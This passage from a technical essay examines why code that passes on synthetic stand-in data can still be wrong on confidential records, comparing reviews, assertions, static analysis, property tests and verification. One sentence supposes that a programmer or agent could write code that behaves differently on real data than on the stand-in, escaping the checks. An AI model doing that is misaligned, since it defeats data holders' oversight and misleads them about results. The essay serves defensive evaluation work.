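3. Two programs can give the same result on every row of the stand-in and different results under those conditions.
4. A passed run therefore cannot show which of the two programs the analyst has written.

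Suppose a clinic wants to know what share of patients it sees within 30 days of a referral. Its `referrals` table has a column for the date of the referral and another for the date of the first appointment. An analyst could write:

```python
wait = (referrals["seen"] - referrals["referred"]).dt.days
print((wait <= 30).mean())
```

Or the analyst could write this, which differs only in the call to `dropna`:

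```python
wait = (referrals["seen"] - referrals["referred"]).dt.days.dropna()
print((wait <= 30).mean())
```

The stand-in has 1,000 referrals, all with both dates, and 750 of the patients waited 30 days or less. Both scripts print 0.75. The real table also has 1,000 referrals. The clinic saw 600 of these patients within 30 days and 200 later, and the other 200 have no appointment date. The script without `dropna` counts the blanks as patients not seen in time and prints 0.60. The script with `dropna` leaves them out, divides 600 by 800 and prints 0.75.

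The right answer depends on what a blank date means. If the clinic never saw those 200 patients, the answer is 60%. If it saw them but forgot to record the date, 75% may be closer. Routine data cleaning can also affect the result. OpenSAFELY turns placeholder dates such as 31 December 9999 into blanks. On a database that kept them, both scripts would print 0.60, provided the software accepts such a distant date, because no dates would be blank and the 200 waits would be calculated as thousands of years.

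A run tests code only on the inputs it uses. For a script that only counts rows, the real data may contain nothing new that matters. But an analyst who can't see the real records usually can't find out whether they contain anything the synthetic data lacked.

There is good evidence that programs can give the same results on test data and different results on other data. Benchmarks for AI systems that turn questions into database queries usually run the AI's query and a human-written one on a test database and accept the AI's query if the results match. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SpotIt*, searched for other databases on which the two queries gave different results. When they accepted a query only if the search found no such database, the measured accuracy of ten systems fell by 11.3% to 14.2%.

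One question in that benchmark asked how many men with Behçet disease had tests in certain years but did not stay in hospital. Both queries returned 2 on the test database, but one counted patients and the other counted examinations, so their results would have differed if even one patient had had two examinations.

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had a small AI model write two solutions to each of 540 programming problems, with some of the tests visible and the rest hidden. Of the 1,020 programs that passed the visible tests, 110 (11%) failed the hidden ones. The programs were short general-purpose functions, so the rate for analyses of medical records could be quite different.

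A passed run rules out errors that would have made the program fail on the stand-in, such as misspelt column names and missing packages. It rules out more errors when the stand-in contains more of the conditions in the real data. A programmer or an agent can also write code that acts differently on real data, and a passed run does not rule this out because the stand-in may never trigger the difference.

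### Reading the code

Reviewers read the code as well as the test results, so they can think about inputs that no test included. In the referral example, a reviewer who sees `dropna` may well ask which patients it removes. The other script is harder to question because nothing in it mentions blanks. A reviewer would have to know that pandas treats a comparison with a blank as false, that the real table has blanks, and what those blanks mean. The pandas manual explains the comparison, but only someone familiar with the clinic's records can explain the blanks.

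Dong's experiment is similar because its reviewer looked for faults in programs that had already passed the visible tests. An AI model from a different company read each of the 110 faulty programs eight times, with the task description and the visible tests. It flagged 30% of them at least once, along with 16% of a sample of correct programs. Reviewers from three families of models all missed 57 of the faulty programs. For 44 of those, two AI raters judged that the task description did not settle what the program should have done. The clinic's question has the same gap, since "seen within 30 days" leaves unclear how to count a patient with no appointment date.

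People miss many errors too, even with the real data in front of them. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, a 2026 article in *Nature*, re-examined 110 studies from journals that require authors to share data and code. Most of these journals also have an editor who checks that the code reproduces the results. Independent researchers could reproduce more than 85% of the published claims, but found coding errors in about 25% of the studies. In some, many observations appeared twice, or the code mislabelled who had received the treatment. The true share is probably higher, because many authors had not shared their raw data or the code that cleaned them.

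In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of error-finding. They divided 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to reproduce a published result, look for coding errors and suggest further checks.

| Team | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 1.70 | 1.00 |
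| People with ChatGPT | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| ChatGPT with minimal human input | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The teams used 2024 versions of ChatGPT, so the trial provides little evidence about current models. Still, the people who used ChatGPT found fewer major errors, which is a warning because a reviewer with an assistant may look in different places. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study with a similar result. Expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time.

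More recent models can find errors in code that runs normally. Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026), in *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, had four versions of a Claude agent review 72 student projects and compared the results with human reviews. The agents noticed errors such as data in reverse chronological order and a benchmark calculated on simulated instead of real data. But each version raised only about a third of the problems in the human reviews. All four missed the same 271 problems, mostly in interpretation, argument and presentation. Spotting a few of these required knowledge of the subject, such as recognizing that share prices had not been adjusted for stock splits.

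The best current models are very good at checking a single calculation. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, detected at least 96.7% of planted errors in medical physics and wrongly flagged at most 4% of correct results. Most of the planted errors were large, and half of the calculations contained one. If only one calculation in 100 were wrong, a checker with exactly those rates would raise about five alarms for every real error:

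$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.967 + 0.99 \times 0.04}{0.01 \times 0.967} \approx 5.1$$

That may be acceptable if each alarm takes a minute to check, but less so if a person has to trace each one through a long program. Edmunds, in *Responsible use of AI in research software*, warns that researchers who know their subject well may not understand exactly what AI-generated code does, although they remain responsible for it. Experienced staff can't find everything by reading either, as Stanley and Totty recall from the Census Bureau's manual vetting.

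### Assertions

An assertion is a line that stops the program if a stated condition is false. The analyst could put this one before either referral script:

```python
assert referrals["seen"].notna().all(), "blank appointment dates"
```

A check for blank appointment dates passes on the stand-in data. On the real data, it stops the script before the script can print 0.60 or 0.75, so the analyst learns about the blanks. But someone had to think that appointment dates might be blank to write the check.

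Some assertions also catch errors whose causes nobody foresaw. If a table should have one row per patient, an assertion that the number of rows equals the number of patients catches extra rows, whether they come from repeated admissions, a patient registered twice or anything else. It would have stopped the faulty join that inflated a hospital's death rate. It would not detect a blank date or a cost in the wrong units, because these don't change the number of rows.

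An assertion is also useless if it never runs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) audited the published materials of an earlier study of AI code reviewers and found that the test code never called the assertions in one of the benchmarks, so a pass on that benchmark meant very little. Python also skips all `assert` statements when run with the `-O` option.

A reviewer may not notice a test that checks nothing. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI graders marked seven copies of a project, each with one planted error. One copy had a test script that read the data but checked nothing, and its marks hardly changed. Marks fell substantially only for a copy that presented random numbers as data from the US Geological Survey. The simplest safeguard is to put an error in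 the stand-in data on purpose, for example by deleting one appointment date, and confirm that the script stops.

### Static analysis and proof

Static analysis examines a program without running it, so it doesn't depend on which rows the stand-in contains. It can confirm that a query reads only approved columns, whatever values they hold. Formal verification goes further and proves that a stated property holds for every input of a specified kind.

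*SpotIt* uses this approach. It translates two queries into logical formulas and searches for a database, with up to a chosen number of rows per table, on which their results differ. If the referral scripts were database queries, one row would be enough to expose the difference. For a single referral with no appointment date, the script without `dropna` gives 0, while the other has nothing to average and returns a blank. Klopfenstein and colleagues limit the number of rows because no method can decide in general whether two queries agree on databases of every size.

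A proof that two queries agree is only as useful as the query used for comparison. When the AI's query and the human-written one differed, the human-written one was often wrong. One human-written query was meant to find the youngest patient with an abnormal protein level, but a mistake in its syntax left part of its condition with no effect. The Behçet question was ambiguous because the hospital might want to count examinations, to measure its workload, or patients, to learn how many people had the disease. A tool can show that the two counts may differ, but somebody has to ask the hospital which one it needs.

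Tools that look for mistakes in method are less reliable. *scicode-lint* (2026) describes one that searches scientific Python code for patterns suggested by an AI model. An AI judge confirmed 85 of its 137 warnings about published code, or 62%. The judge confirmed 67% of the warnings about reproducibility but only 11% of those about model training, so a reviewer would waste a lot of time checking the training warnings.

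### Which checks support which claims

A data holder who approves a program may be relying on several claims about it. In this table, "establishes" means a properly conducted check can settle the claim, and "partly" means the check can catch some violations but miss others.

| Claim | Reading the code | Stand-in run | Static analysis | Checks during the real run | Output checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
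| The code runs on the real data | Partly | Partly | Partly | Establishes | Cannot address |
| It uses only permitted data | Partly | Partly | Establishes | Establishes | Partly |
| It computes the stated quantity | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Cannot address |
| The quantity answers the question | Partly | Cannot address | Cannot address | Partly | Cannot address |
| The outputs reveal nobody | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

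Before the run, the data holder can determine only whether the code uses only permitted data, and this requires code in which a tool can trace every column. The tool may fail on a Python script that builds column names while it runs, so it is simpler to have the secure system block access to all other data.

A completed run shows that the code runs, but only on that version of the data, and it is much weaker evidence that the result is right. *CausalVerify* (2026) gave seven AI models 100 tasks each that required estimating a causal effect. Of the 426 programs that ran, 66 (15.5%) gave a wrong answer, including 6 of 94 for Claude Opus and 16 of 78 for the older GPT-4o. In the power-grid tests by Wu and colleagues, some programs produced the right number despite doing the wrong analysis.

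Output checkers cannot make up for this, because they look for signs of disclosure, and a wrong percentage is usually as safe to release as a right one. No check can fully establish that the outputs reveal nobody, because a reader may combine them with other information, and even differential privacy only limits that risk.

Checks during the real run can help clarify what question the analysis should answer. If they show that a fifth of appointment dates are blank, the analyst has a reason to ask the clinic what it wants to count. Someone who knows the clinic might have raised this while reading the code, but a successful run on stand-in data would not have prompted anyone to ask.

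### Stand-ins with known defects

The stand-in becomes a harder test if the programmer adds defects for which the correct result is known. In the referral example, the programmer could delete the appointment dates of 200 patients, 150 of whom had waited 30 days or less. One script would then print 0.60 and the other would still print 0.75. A programmer who has written only one of them still has to decide whether deleting those dates should change the result. If the programmer adds one kind of defect at a time, it is clear which kind caused any change.

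Known defects can also be used to test how well the checks work. Dong prepared 280 small tables of scientific measurements and put one fault in each of 140. A set of rules written from the tables' documentation flagged 92 of the faulty tables and none of the clean ones. An AI reviewer flagged 65 faulty tables and four clean ones. Together they flagged 112 of the faulty tables.

The rules could catch faults that break a documented limit, such as a −999 in a column of positive measurements. The AI did better with mixed units and swapped columns. One table listed a material with three kinds of atom whose radii spanned 135 picometres, but gave their average radius as 1.6. The AI worked out that this was impossible, and the average was in a different unit. But it missed the fault in all 40 tables with duplicated rows or a shuffled column, though each had only 120 rows. A short program can count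 exact duplicates in a table of any size.

These experiments measured how well checks find planted faults. They did not test whether seeded stand-ins prevent failures on confidential records, which depends on how closely the planted defects match the real ones. The data holder is best placed to choose which defects to plant, because its staff have seen what goes wrong in the records.

### Tests that generate their own inputs

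In a property-based test, the programmer states a rule that should hold for every input, and software generates many inputs to look for a counterexample. *Teralizer* (2025) illustrates the benefit with a function that should remove minus signs but has a fault that turns positive numbers negative. A test that tries only 0 will pass, but almost any test that generates a range of numbers will find the fault.

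For the referral scripts, one rule could be that adding a patient whom the clinic has never seen must lower the share seen within 30 days, unless that share is already zero. The script with `dropna` breaks this rule on the first suitable table. But the software must generate tables with blank dates. Otherwise, it will produce hundreds of stand-ins that lack them, as the original did.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) planted faults in 40 software projects to compare kinds of test. On average, each property-based test found about 50 times as many faults as an ordinary one. Property-based tests found 76% of the faults they caught within the first 20 generated inputs, so they need not take long. Some of the most effective rules were very simple, such as requiring a function to return the right type of value.

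*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. In the four pieces of software it examined, property-based tests found only 3 of 366 planted faults that hand-written tests had missed. The two results are compatible, because property-based tests can find many faults that other tests would also have found. The paper also describes tests whose expected values change with the fault, so they pass whether the code is right or wrong. Holding the expected values fixed let the same 13 tests in one piece of software find 21 faults instead of 12.

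Both studies planted faults in the programs rather than in the data. Planting faults in programs is a better way to judge tests than counting the lines of code they run, according to *Etna* (2026), but it does not show how the programs would handle unfamiliar records.

An agent can also write such tests. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes one that works out rules from a Python package's code and documentation, tests them and reports bugs. An agent could do the same for a medical analysis, but if the documentation doesn't say that appointment dates may be blank, the agent will have to guess whether they can be.

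### A second program

Another way to find silent errors is to have two people, or two AI models, write the analysis separately from the same description. The data holder runs both programs on the real data and compares the results. If one person wrote the referral script with `dropna` and the other without, the results would agree on the stand-in but differ by 15 percentage points on the real data, and someone would have to find out why. Unlike an assertion or a seeded defect, this comparison can expose the blank dates even if nobody predicted them.

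The replication project reported in *Nature* included 23 studies in which researchers rewrote the analysis in different statistical software. They found major differences in three and minor ones in ten. Some of these differences may have come from the software rather than from mistakes in the original code. Still, more than half of the studies had a difference that needed explaining, which is a strong argument for writing a second program when the result is important.

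The method fails when both programs contain the same mistake. If each program had the 15.5% error rate from *CausalVerify* and the errors were independent, both would be wrong only about 2.4% of the time (0.155 × 0.155), and they would not always be wrong in the same way. But errors are unlikely to be independent when both programmers work from the same incomplete description. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) attributes many failed reproductions to choices about how to treat missing values, whom to include and how to transform the variables. Two analysts who both drop blanks out of habit will both get 75%. Two copies of the same AI model seem especially likely to share a habit, so it makes sense to use models from different companies or have a person write one of the programs.

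### A first run that reports only counts

The data holder can also split the real run into stages. First, a short program reports only rounded counts, such as the number of rows, blanks in each column, repeated patient numbers and dates in the wrong order. The analyst uses these counts to correct the main program before it runs on the real data. For the clinic, the counts would show that about 200 of the 1,000 referrals have no appointment date. The analyst could then ask what a blank means before seeing a result of either 60% or 75%.

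The first stage should not report the share of patients seen in time, or the analyst may be tempted to handle blanks in whichever way gives the better figure.

OpenSAFELY's researchers can already use counts like these to check the real data, though the Bennett Institute does not report how many errors the checks prevent. The main drawback is the extra run and round of output checking. A row count would also help predict memory failures like the Pharmacy First script's. But it would not show how much memory each step needs, so running the code on gradually larger samples would be a better test of scale.

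### Verification

With verification, a server runs the researcher's analysis on the confidential data but reports only how close the result is to the synthetic one. This can warn a researcher not to trust a synthetic estimate. It does not show whether the program is correct, as the referral scripts demonstrate:

| Script | Stand-in result | Real result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without `dropna` | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
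| With `dropna` | 75% | 75% | None |

If the clinic never saw the 200 patients with blank dates, the script without `dropna` is correct. But verification shows a large difference for that script and perfect agreement for the wrong one, because the wrong script drops the patients who make the real data differ from the synthetic data. A researcher who took agreement as a sign of correct code would choose the wrong script.

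### What feedback from the real run costs in privacy

Any feedback from the real data, even a failed assertion, reveals something about them. If a script stops because it asserted that no stroke patient is over 95, the researcher learns that at least one is.

Rounded counts are safer, but they are most useful for common defects. If the report rounds to the nearest 10, a researcher will still learn that about 200 dates are blank. If only one age contains text, the count will round to zero, although that record could stop the program. Adding random noise to the counts hides rare defects in much the same way. For these defects, it may be better for a staff member to look at the record and correct the code without telling the researcher what the record contained.

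Verification can reveal far more than its short answers suggest. *Providing Access to Confidential Research Data Through Synthesis and Verification* (2017) warns that someone could combine several answers to estimate confidential values too accurately. Suppose a researcher could ask whether the real number of patients seen in time was above any chosen value. With 1,000 referrals there are 1,001 possible numbers, from 0 to 1,000. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the possibilities, and ten answers can distinguish 1,024 of them:

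$$2^{10} = 1{,}024 > 1{,}001$$

Ten exact answers would therefore reveal the exact count. If the researcher then left out one known patient and asked again, the change in the count could show whether the clinic had seen that patient in time.

The 2017 study proposes adding noise to the answers with differential privacy, and tests the idea on the size of regression coefficients in data on US federal employees. *Differentially Private Verification of Survey-Weighted Estimates* (Lin and Reiter, 2024) does the same for totals and averages from surveys that weight some people more than others. Its simulations suggest the noisy answers can still be useful. But each answer uses up part of the privacy budget, as any other noisy result does.
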